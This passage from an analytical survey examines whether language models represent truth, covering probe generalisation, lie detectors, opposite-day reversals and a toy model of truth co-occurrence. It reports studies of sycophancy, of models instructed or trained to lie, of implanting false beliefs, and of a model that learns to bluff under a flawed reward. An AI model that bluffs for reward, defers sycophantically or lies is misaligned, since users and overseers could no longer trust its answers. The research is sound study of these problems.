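A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. These kinds are more varied than cities and sums, so the result seems to support a single notion of truth. But the ethical examples make me doubt that truth is what the five kinds share. Ying and colleagues labeled an ethical statement by whether it described acceptable behavior, yet "I lied to the jury" might be a true report of something wrong. If a probe trained on facts gives that statement a low score, it is responding to something broader than truth, such as whether a statement is acceptable or fitting. Fiction raises a milder version of this problem. "Frodo carried the ring to Mordor" is not literally true, but we can treat it as short for a true claim about a novel.

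The probes failed on sycophantic answers, in which a model adopts the user's opinion. To collect examples, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and preferred a particular answer. They counted the second response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and as honest if the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these examples, barely better than guessing.

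This result is weaker evidence about truth than it seems, because the labels are based on the model's original answer, whether or not it was correct. A model that switches from a wrong answer to the expert's right one is labeled as lying. A model that defers to a mathematician also may not take its new answer to be false. The probes may have failed because they respond to truth, or to what the model takes to be true in context, while the labels recorded whether the answer changed.

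When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, it did about as well on each one as the best probe trained for that dataset alone. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on narrower datasets had not revealed it. They think truth directions form a spectrum from general to specific. They found several directions that worked across all the datasets. After removing these and the partly shared directions from the activations, they still found directions that worked for one kind of truth but barely worked for the others.

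However, a probe that works on every dataset may combine several unrelated signals. Suppose one number in the activations is positive for true facts and zero for answers to opinionated users, and another is positive for unswayed answers and zero for plain facts. A probe that adds the two numbers will do well on both datasets, even though the numbers have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones. One of their datasets labels true statements as lies, because the user has asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. A probe that fits those labels as well as the others has learned something more complicated than truth. A probe's success on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on is therefore better evidence for a shared signal than the combined probe's success.

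*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* describes research by Hadas Orgad and colleagues that points the other way. Their probes carried over between similar tasks, such as two tests of factual recall, but not between very different ones, and they concluded that language models have several distinct notions of truthfulness. Other researchers have drawn the same conclusion from the angles between probes. Ying and colleagues show that ordinary angles can be misleading. If every activation has nearly the same first number, then two probes can give that number very different weights and still agree about every statement. They therefore used a measure that discounts such differences:

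similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary in each direction. This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The right angle that Poulis and colleagues found between probes trained with and without a question may therefore exaggerate the difference, though performance did drop at some layers.

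Language models may learn several related truth signals, rather than a single notion of truth or a set of unrelated ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that the directions for different categories of fact had much the same arrangement relative to each other across fourteen small models. This similarity didn't seem to come from the models having learned from a common teacher model.

Post-training seems to affect this arrangement. Ying and colleagues compared assistants with their base models, which have only learned to predict text. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version and 0.62 in the assistant version. In an 8-billion-weight Llama, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The researchers suggest that this separation may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. The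 comparison doesn't establish cause, so the separation might also be a side effect of whatever makes assistants sycophantic.

To test whether the directions influence answers, the researchers steered the 8-billion-weight model by pushing its activations along a chosen direction while it ran. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing along the specific directions widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers by an average of 0.05, raising the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Pushing along the general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07, lowering those odds by about 7%.

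This is only weak evidence that the model uses the specific signals and ignores the general one, because all the test questions were factual, which gave directions learned from factual statements an advantage. The researchers had found the general direction partly from sycophantic answers, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The effects were also small. Steering mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favored, and did not reliably change the answers themselves.

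### Is falsity the mirror image of truth?

All these probes place statements on a line from true to false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a probe with only two labels has to classify a statement as true or false even if the model has no information about it. They studied 16 open-weight models with about 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their statements concerned the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and some, which they labeled "neither", used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

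Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three probes, which separate true, false, and "neither" statements from the rest, and combined them. Their method also uses the activations for every token instead of only the last, since the word that settles a statement's truth may come earlier. The combined probe generalized to new subjects better than the older methods did. Probes with two labels often confidently classified statements about the invented cities as true or false.

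The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. Their effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set contains, was 1.93. Two opposite directions would lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1, while the maximum for any two directions is 2. The researchers conclude that models treat truth and falsity as related rather than as opposite poles, and that a separate signal marks statements that are neither true nor false.

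That would matter for a concept of truth, because on Horwich's account confidence in a statement and confidence in its denial should mirror each other. But I find another explanation at least as plausible. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks truth and the second tracks familiarity. True statements have the activation (1, 1), false ones have (−1, 1), and statements with invented names have (0, −1). Truth and falsity are then exact mirror images, because they differ only in the sign of the first number.

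We get a direction for "true" by subtracting the average of the other two groups, (−0.5, 0), from (1, 1), which gives (1.5, 1). The same procedure for "false" gives (−1.5, 1). These two directions are far from opposite because each also has to separate familiar statements from unfamiliar ones. Their effective rank, by the usual formula, is about 1.96. The example shows that the result from the 16 models is compatible with a single line from truth to falsity, though it doesn't prove that this happened in those models.

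Some independent evidence suggests that familiarity could play this role. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) used the probability a model gives to a statement's final name or term to estimate how familiar the model is with the statement. The probabilities were generally highest for true and false statements, lower for fictional ones, and lowest for statements with invented names. The signal for "neither" might therefore be a signal for strange words. To tell the two apart, researchers would need familiar statements whose truth the model has no way to determine, such as "The number of grains of sand in Egypt is even."

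Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intended the invented names to stand for things a model cannot have learned, so they might accept much of this. But a person who has never heard of Staakess has no opinion about the statement, which is different from judging it to be neither true nor false. A signal for lacking information would help a system with a concept of truth to withhold judgment, but it isn't a third truth value.

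The researchers also steered the models by shifting activations along their truth direction. They gave the models true sentences without the last word, such as "The city of Riga is in". The shift changed the probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", more than that of a random one. The direction from Bürger and colleagues' method had nearly as large an effect, and the mass-mean direction had a much smaller one. So the researchers' direction probably isn't just a pattern in the labels. But "Latvia" is also the word that normally comes next, so the test doesn't clearly separate truth from likely text.

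### Separating truth from its usual companions

True statements tend to be more likely than false ones, and assistants learn in post-training that users want true answers. A probe meant to detect truth could therefore be detecting likelihood or what users want. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Researchers can test this directly by constructing cases in which truth and the suspected proxy conflict, such as true statements that are less likely than false ones.

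von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for three proxies, using Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and two Gemma models. They started with a plain truth probe, trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, with and without "not".

To separate truth from likelihood, one experiment showed the model a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, along with examples of wrong answers, so that it would predict another wrong answer. On Llama, the plain truth probe still ranked true answers above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98, so likelihood does not explain its success. To separate truth from a character's belief, another experiment told the model to play somebody who privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but might or might not say so. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.62.

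The probe did worst when truth conflicted with instructions. The researchers asked a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while the incorrect one, "[11]", followed it. The probe's AUROC was 0.07, meaning it nearly always ranked the incorrect answer above the correct one. The probe had learned from bare statements rather than conversations, which may explain part of the failure, but a version adapted to conversations scored only 0.11.

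Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on the same simple facts plus questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. For these added questions, the true answer was both disobedient and unlikely. The new probe scored 1.00 on all three tests. As they point out, this is not very surprising, because they had designed the training set to remove these confusions. But it does show that the model's activations contain more than likelihood, obedience and the character's belief. Otherwise, no training set could have produced a linear probe that ranked "(13)" above "[11]" and also passed the other tests. The probe's training data also covered only cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, not the arithmetic it was tested on.

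This is some of the best evidence that models have a signal for truth that is separate from the properties that usually accompany it. It also casts doubt on earlier probes, since a probe can score well on ordinary statements while responding largely to whether an answer is the one the situation calls for. Probes may still be relying on other proxies for truth. On Gemma 4, a 31-billion-weight model from 2026, an older lie-detection probe scored nearly perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 when the model was told to play characters who deny basic facts.

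In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same confusion in Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights. They trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Then they told the model that it was opposite day and added two examples of reversed answers. The probe's classifications reversed, so it now labeled incorrect answers as correct. The model's answers reversed too, and only 12% of them were factually correct. The probe had apparently learned to identify the answer the model should give, which is the false one on opposite day.

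Adding opposite-day examples to the training set fixed this problem, but even the improved probe reversed in long conversations where the model was role-playing. It reversed on questions about the topic of conversation, while staying mostly right about general science. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Burns's method, which uses no labels. It usually did better than guessing when there was no earlier conversation. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than guessing on questions relevant to that conversation and was sometimes unreliable even on general ones.

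### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models released before 2026, with 2 to 70 billion weights. Outside researchers can't probe the strongest commercial models, because the developers don't publish the weights. The evidence on larger open-weight models is more about lying than about plain true and false statements.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. The researchers chose trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, then used instructions to make it answer honestly or lie. Two of the detectors were probes that read the model's activations, one on its answer and the other on its reply when asked afterward whether it had lied. Both probes tended to work better on more capable models. On GLM 5.1, the best detector that read activations at a single layer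 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5.

The improvement could mean that more capable models have a clearer signal for truth, or just that they follow instructions to lie more consistently, which would make the lies easier to detect. The probes did much worse on models trained to lie, such as one that assumed its user was a woman and denied knowing the user's gender. Typical balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the probe that read the answer, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the one that used the follow-up question. When a model is instructed to lie, the probes may therefore be partly detecting the instruction.

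Larger models don't necessarily have a more stable signal for truth either. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the signal most easily in the largest Gemma model they tested. When they repeated the conversations with smaller ones, the verdicts shifted somewhat less in the model with 12 billion weights and hardly at all in the one with 4 billion.

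## How the distinction can arise from training

A model may predict text better if it can tell true statements from false ones, even though text prediction doesn't reward truth directly. Someone who has just written that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can use that to help predict the second.

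Text prediction can produce other concepts, such as concepts of objects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found that a large Llama model could usually name an object from its description. Its activations for different objects also matched people's judgments of which objects are alike. But truth needs a separate explanation, because true statements don't share a subject the way descriptions of the Moon do.

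### Why tracking truth helps with prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

To check this, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.09% of the events were certainly false. If these events were scattered at random, the chance that two events from one article were both certainly false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.0009. So if one event in an article was certainly false, another event in the same article had about a 4% chance of being certainly false, rather than about 2%.

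This is weaker evidence than it seems, because labels of this kind normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The bomb did not explode", the explosion is labeled certainly false even if the sentence is true. So the figures show that events reported as not happening cluster together, not that false claims do. The hypothesis is still plausible, since encyclopedias and conspiracy websites differ greatly in how often they are right, but we can't tell from the news articles how strong the effect is in the text that models learn from.

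Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy world in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, both are random. True and false examples don't differ in style, so a model can tell them apart only by knowing the facts.

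Suppose that ρ is 0.8, that there are N possible attributes, where N is very large, and that two models have both memorized every correct attribute. We can measure a model's error on a token in bits, as −log₂ of the probability it gave to that token. One model gives the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over all N attributes, whether or not the first attribute was correct. The other gives the correct second attribute a probability of 1 if the first attribute was correct, and gives all N attributes equal probability if it was not.

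| Model | Error on true examples (80%) | Error on false examples (20%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores truth | 0.32 | log₂ N + 2.32 | 0.2 log₂ N + 0.72 |
| Tracks truth | 0 | log₂ N | 0.2 log₂ N |

Tracking truth saves 0.32 bits on 80% of the examples and 2.32 bits on the other 20%, an average of about 0.72 bits. For any value of ρ, the saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ),

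which mathematicians call the binary entropy of ρ. It measures how uncertain we are about whether an example is true before we read it. The saving is largest, at one full bit, when half the examples are true. At 99% it is only about 0.08 bits, and if every example is true there is nothing to gain.

### How a small network detects a false pair

The formula shows that a truth signal would pay, but not how a network could compute one. Ravfogel and colleagues found a mechanism in a network with a single layer. Each token it reads adds a list of numbers to a total. "France" adds a positive number to the entry for its stored attribute, Paris, and a negative number to its own entry. "Paris" does the reverse. With all these numbers set to 1 or −1, the totals look like this:

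| | France | Japan | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" adds | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| "Paris" adds | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "Tokyo" adds | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total for "France Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for "France Tokyo" | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The numbers cancel when the attribute in the text matches the stored one; otherwise they remain, and the total is a longer vector. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so here it is 0 for the true pair and 2 for the false one. In a trained network, the numbers are not all equal and cancel only partially, but the true pair still gives the shorter vector.

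The next step is normalization, a standard operation in language models that divides a vector by its length. Suppose the second subject is Italy, and everything else in the vector has a length of 2, including a 1 in the entry for Rome. After "France Paris", the whole vector has a length of 2, so the entry for Rome becomes 0.5. After "France Tokyo", the length is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, so the entry for Rome and the leftover entry for Paris both become 0.35. Larger entries give higher probabilities, so the network predicts "Rome" more confidently after the true pair.

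Normalization also lets a linear probe find the signal. Before normalization, false pairs lie in many directions around the true ones, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate the two groups at the first attribute. But part of the vector is the same in every example. Normalization divides the vector by its length, which makes that part larger when the vector is shorter, so a probe can then use it to tell true from false.

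Nobody designed this signal for truth, and it affects what the network predicts, but it falls well short of the requirements for a concept. After a false pair, the network only becomes less sure of what comes next, like the monkeys that stop responding to an unreliable caller. Nothing more follows from the falsity of "France Tokyo", because the generator picks false attributes at random. The hidden bit also applies to the whole example rather than to either statement, so the network may be tracking whether a passage is reliable, which in this toy world always matches whether its statements are true.

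### From memorizing facts to separating true from false

A network can't classify "France Tokyo" as false until it has stored "France Paris", so we expect memorization to come first. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer network with all its weights trained, using 512 subjects and 99% true examples. The network memorized the attributes within about 1,000 training batches, and at that stage it predicted the memorized attribute even after a false pair. A probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the network became less confident after false pairs at roughly the same time. A higher share of true examples delayed this separation, which never appeared in this network when every example was true.

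Small language models trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. But each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so this experiment doesn't show that a signal learned from one type would carry over to another.

For models trained on ordinary text, the evidence is less direct. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 gave the correct completion of a factual sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. When the researchers shifted its activations from the average for false statements toward the average for true ones, the probability of the correct completion tended to rise, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but a model that had only learned to continue patterns would also be more likely to complete a sentence falsely after seeing false sentences.

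Ravfogel and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, saved at different points in its training. They measured how often it completed facts correctly, how accurately a probe classified the surrounding statements as true or false, and how much more uncertain the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
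|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Memorization rises quickly and then slows, while the extra uncertainty keeps growing. The phases overlap much more in Pythia than in the toy world, perhaps because new facts kept appearing throughout its training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Their account of why a truth signal is useful is therefore better supported than their account of how large models compute it.

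### Truthful and untruthful writers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) earlier proposed a related explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. No source on the web is right about everything, but many sources that are reliable on different subjects, such as medicine and geography, resemble each other in style or in the facts they agree on. A model that groups these sources together, into what the paper calls a persona, can predict what one of them would write about a subject even if it has never seen that source write about it. Ravfogel's toy world is harder for a model because it has no differences of style to help.

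Joshi and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that mostly concern common misconceptions. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that false answers to these questions appear often in training text, so a model that imitates people will often give them. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a small assistant, on truthful answers to some of the questions. On questions about unrelated facts, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Training on false answers lowered the share to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not help. Since the training answers contained little information relevant to the test questions, the training may have changed which kind of writer the model imitated.

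The model may instead have simply learned to deny things, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a difference within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on invented arithmetic. Each operator had two readings. For example, combining 3 and 2 gave 5 on one reading and 1 on the other. The researchers chose one reading at random and called it true. Some of the imaginary writers in the training text mostly used the true readings, and others mostly the false ones. If a writer had used the true readings of three operators, the model predicted that the same writer would use the true reading of a fourth. A model trained on text whose writers were each right about different operators did not do this consistently.

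Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, regardless of who was writing. The model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the writer. This resembles the ability to distinguish what is true from what somebody says.

But the label "true" is arbitrary in this experiment. In one version, two writers were truthful and two were untruthful, and the researchers had picked the true readings at random. If we swapped the labels, the training text would have the same structure, just as the logic gate behaves the same whichever voltage we call true. The model learned that there were two groups of writers, but it could not have learned from the text which group was right.

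### Truth or consensus?

True and false statements differ in Ravfogel's toy world because correct attributes recur and random errors don't, so "true" there amounts to "frequent in training". If most of the examples were "Australia Sydney", the network would store Sydney, and "Australia Canberra" would produce the signal for falsehood. The network might therefore learn a concept of consensus instead of truth. People also take repetition as a sign of truth, but someone with a concept of truth can understand that nearly everybody might be wrong.

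Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, separated truth from frequency by training models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. He measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all the possible wrong solutions).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. It is important to add up the probabilities of the wrong solutions, because a model that gave 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten wrong ones would rank the correct solution first without favoring correctness overall.

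When the errors were random, the correct solutions had a 59% share in a model with 86 million weights, but three smaller models showed no preference for them. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, no model preferred the correct solutions, which had shares between 44% and 49%. Differences in length caused most of the small shortfall from 50%. In models with up to 3 billion weights, the share was about 55% to 57% for random errors and about 50% for a consistent false rule. Frequency also mattered, since a model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule.

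Krestnikov concludes that text prediction has no inherent "truth compass". Training filtered out errors that contradicted each other, but it mostly didn't filter out falsehoods that were consistent, as many myths are. It did favor the correct solutions over one false rule, for reasons he couldn't identify, but his general result is convincing for the text he used.

However, unlike Krestnikov's false rules, myths in real text tend to conflict with text on other subjects. A flat Earth is hard to reconcile with time zones, eclipses and flight routes, which people mention even when they aren't arguing about the shape of the Earth. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their toy world leaves out such logical links. A model that learns these links can favor a minority view because it fits better with everything else. The model would still be tracking coherence rather than truth, so a large enough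 body of consistent falsehoods could mislead it.

Sources also differ in reliability. In an essay from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, Owain Evans argues that a model answering without written reasoning usually pools many human answers, giving more weight to sources that resemble truthful ones. This could let it reject a popular myth that doctors and encyclopedias reject. Evans notes that pooling will usually fail where nearly everyone shares a bias. A model that reasons before answering can also reach the truth by working through the evidence.

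On questions about common misconceptions, a model's activations can contain information that its confident answers don't. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared ways to identify correct answers on TruthfulQA. Methods based on the model's output, such as asking it how likely its answer was to be true, scored 0.44 to 0.64, while probes trained on labeled activations scored 0.80 to 0.94. The two approaches did about equally well on ordinary questions. The probes must have used something besides the model's confidence, but because they were trained on labeled misconceptions, they may have learned how myths are typically worded or which answers reliable sources give.

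Some evidence also suggests that models represent what people believed separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared false claims that people in some past era believed with false claims that they did not. The direction that separated these two groups was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. So the truth direction did not just track whether a historical community would have accepted a claim, though it could still track what people accept today.

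Other results support the consensus objection. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a strong association leads a model to make a mistake, the model uses nearly the same internal process as when it recalls a fact. For instance, if a model named Sydney as Australia's capital because it strongly associated the two, its activations might look like those for a correct answer. The study concludes that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has stored, not whether the answer is correct. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that researchers could implant false claims in a model by training it on artificial documents that asserted them. Standard truth probes then placed these claims closer to known truths than to known falsehoods.

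These results show that the signal depends on what a model has learned, but people who have a concept of truth can be misled too. The evidence people use to decide what is true differs from what they mean by "true". A jury relies on witnesses without thinking that a fact is whatever the witnesses say. The consensus objection is therefore strongest against the toy network, which has no way to represent an attribute as both frequent and false. Large models can report that many people believe something false, so they have some way to distinguish popularity from truth. Text prediction would reward making this distinction, because writers often describe a common belief and then explain why it is wrong.

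### Training on answers that a program can check

Post-training can add a reward that doesn't depend on how often people say something. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a method for this, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model tries different lines of reasoning on problems such as mathematics exercises, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the program checks proofs, a common mistake gets no more reward than a rare one. But the reward is only as reliable as the check. A proof checker doesn't test whether the axioms are true, and tests of a computer program can miss bugs. Some methods use another model as the checker. *TruthRL* (2025), which used rewards to reduce made-up answers in models of several sizes, reports that the quality of the checker mattered as much as the design of the reward.

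Ordinary post-training seems to leave the truth signal for simple facts largely intact. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama and Mistral models before and after developers turned them into assistants. In Llama 3.1, a probe trained on the original model classified statements about cities with 96% accuracy when applied to the assistant, and a probe trained on the assistant itself reached 95%. Across six subjects, the accuracy of the two kinds of probe never differed by more than 4 percentage points. The original model's truth direction also switched the assistant's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as the assistant's own direction did. By contrast, the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed a great deal. However, Ying and colleagues found that post-training separated sycophantic answers from other kinds of truth,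 so the stability may be limited to plain factual statements.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide direct evidence about checkable rewards in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. For example, if the facts are p1 and p2, and the rules are "p1 and p2 give p3" and "p3 gives p4", then p4 follows. If the last rule were "p6 gives p4", p4 would not follow. To show that a goal did not follow, the model had to list everything that did follow, and a program checked the list.

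The researchers deliberately put a flaw in the reward. The model earned an amount b for claiming that the goal followed, even without a valid proof. For correctly saying that it didn't follow, the model earned r, but only if its list passed the check, which happened with probability p. When the goal doesn't follow, the honest answer therefore pays better on average if

p × r > b.

Before this training, one version of the model produced lists that passed 77% of the time. If the two rewards were equal, an honest answer would earn 77% as much as a bluff. If r were 1.4 times b, an honest answer would earn 108% as much. In most runs below the break-even point, the model learned to bluff. In some runs just below it, though, the model improved its lists quickly enough that it went back to answering honestly. No run above the break-even point ended with the model bluffing on nearly every puzzle.

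Ten of the models that learned to bluff had started from the version with the 77% success rate. Bottman and Oblomkov applied a probe that they had trained on that version's activations before the reward training. In all ten models, the probe still distinguished between goals that followed and goals that did not, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the reward training had changed the answers without erasing the distinction. But the scores had shifted so far that the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of the goals that did not follow. The probe may have been responding partly to the answer the model was about to give. It was also trained and tested on the same kind of puzzle, so it may detect something specific to these puzzles rather than truth in general.

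Rewarding correct answers also improved accuracy, while giving the same average reward at random did not. For comparison, the researchers ran a "lottery" that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate. In runs where honest answers remained common, the share of valid lists rose from 77% to about 86% with the checker but stayed at 77% with the lottery. Rewarding only answers that pass a check can therefore make a model better at working out what is true, at least where a program can check the answers.

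This improvement may be mostly in reasoning. *VeriLogic* (2026) used the proof checker Lean to guide training on logic problems, and found small average gains when models answered immediately and larger ones when they wrote out their reasoning first. Researchers disagree about how much reasoning improves when training rewards only the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a solution as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and still found an improvement. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning may be easy to check but have no influence on its answer, or may influence the answer but leave out key steps.

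Dummett argued that tables of truth values leave out the aim of saying what is true. Training with a checker supplies a rough version of that aim by rewarding correct answers. But the aim matches truth only as closely as the reward does. The bluffing models learned to make whichever claim earned the most reward, and their activations still distinguished the puzzles on which that claim was false.

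## Whether models rely on the distinction when they answer or play a part

A truth probe might detect a signal that has no effect on a model's answers, much as engine noise can indicate a car's speed without moving the car. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along truth directions, the odds of a correct answer changed by only 5% to 7%.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, who had earlier shown that early truth probes failed on negated sentences, proposed four standards for treating a model's internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. Having beliefs doesn't amount to having a concept of truth, but a state that did badly on these standards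 could hardly be what a model uses to tell truth from falsity.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things the model should know. Using probes, Azaria and Mitchell found a state that was accurate on plain facts but not on negated ones. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. However, researchers can only check accuracy on settled questions, where the true claims are also the ones that scientists accept and that anyone can verify online. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the state follows truth, scientific acceptance, or what can be verified online.

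A state is coherent if it represents equivalent statements alike and a statement and its negation as opposites. For example, it should be the same for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". A state that marked "Seven is larger than two" as true but "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false would be incoherent. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that followed what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as one that followed the truth.

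Uniformity means that one way of reading the state works across subjects. Marks and Tegmark's probes came close to this when they carried over from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, but they did not carry over from "larger than" to "smaller than". Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model might track truth differently for different subjects, and it would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that we could read.

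A model uses the state if the state affects its answers the way a belief would. Suppose we ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, while pushing its activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state may not affect its answer. Use is hard to test because the same belief can lead to different behavior, as when an honest person and a liar both rely on knowing the truth but say opposite things.

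### Three readings of the signal

Imagine a prompt that describes a novel in which New York is the capital of France, and a character named Pierre who thinks the capital is Lyon. A signal inside the model could then have any of three meanings:

- True: it favors Paris.
- True in this text: it favors New York.
- Believed by this speaker: it favors Lyon when Pierre is talking.

The three readings agree on a list of bare facts, so a probe trained on such a list could have learned any of them. Telling them apart requires cases where the world, the text and the speaker conflict.

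### What the text says

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a probe's output for one statement depends on the statement before it. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights and two versions of the 7-billion-weight model OLMo. In one experiment, the text gave a description of a picture the model could not see, such as "Four children are playing in some water," followed by a statement such as "The children are wet." Only the text could indicate whether the children in this picture were wet, because the model could not have learned that in training.

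The signal changed with the accompanying text. In the smaller Llama 2 model, a probe trained without descriptions gave the statements an average probability of being true of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.67 after a description that supported them, and 0.31 after one that contradicted them. For a probe trained with descriptions, the averages were 0.90 after a supporting description and 0.10 after a contradicting one.

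But with the probe trained without descriptions, an unrelated description changed the score about as much as the relevant one did. The researchers also told the model that the description was incorrect. If it is incorrect that four children are playing in water, there is little reason to think they are wet. Yet the average score from the probe trained with descriptions fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. This suggests that the signal responds to what a text mentions nearly as much as to what it asserts.

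The same change had a larger effect on school science questions, where it lowered the average from 0.92 to 0.60. We would expect the opposite from a careful reader. The science premises were true, so a model could have used its own knowledge and ignored the label "incorrect", but for the pictures it had only the text.

Schouten and colleagues also found some evidence that models use the distinction. When they shifted the larger Llama 2 model's activations for a premise toward falsity, the probe's scores dropped by up to about ten percentage points for statements that followed from the premise and rose for statements that contradicted it. So the signal for one statement helps to determine the signal for the next, although they measured only the probe's scores, not the model's answers.

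### What a character believes

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, the study of stories in which somebody is wrong about the color of an object, also examined how models keep the believed color separate from the real one. It used open-weight Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, mostly with 7 or 14 billion weights. A typical text was "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The researchers copied a small part of the model's activations from one text into another and checked whether the model's answer changed.

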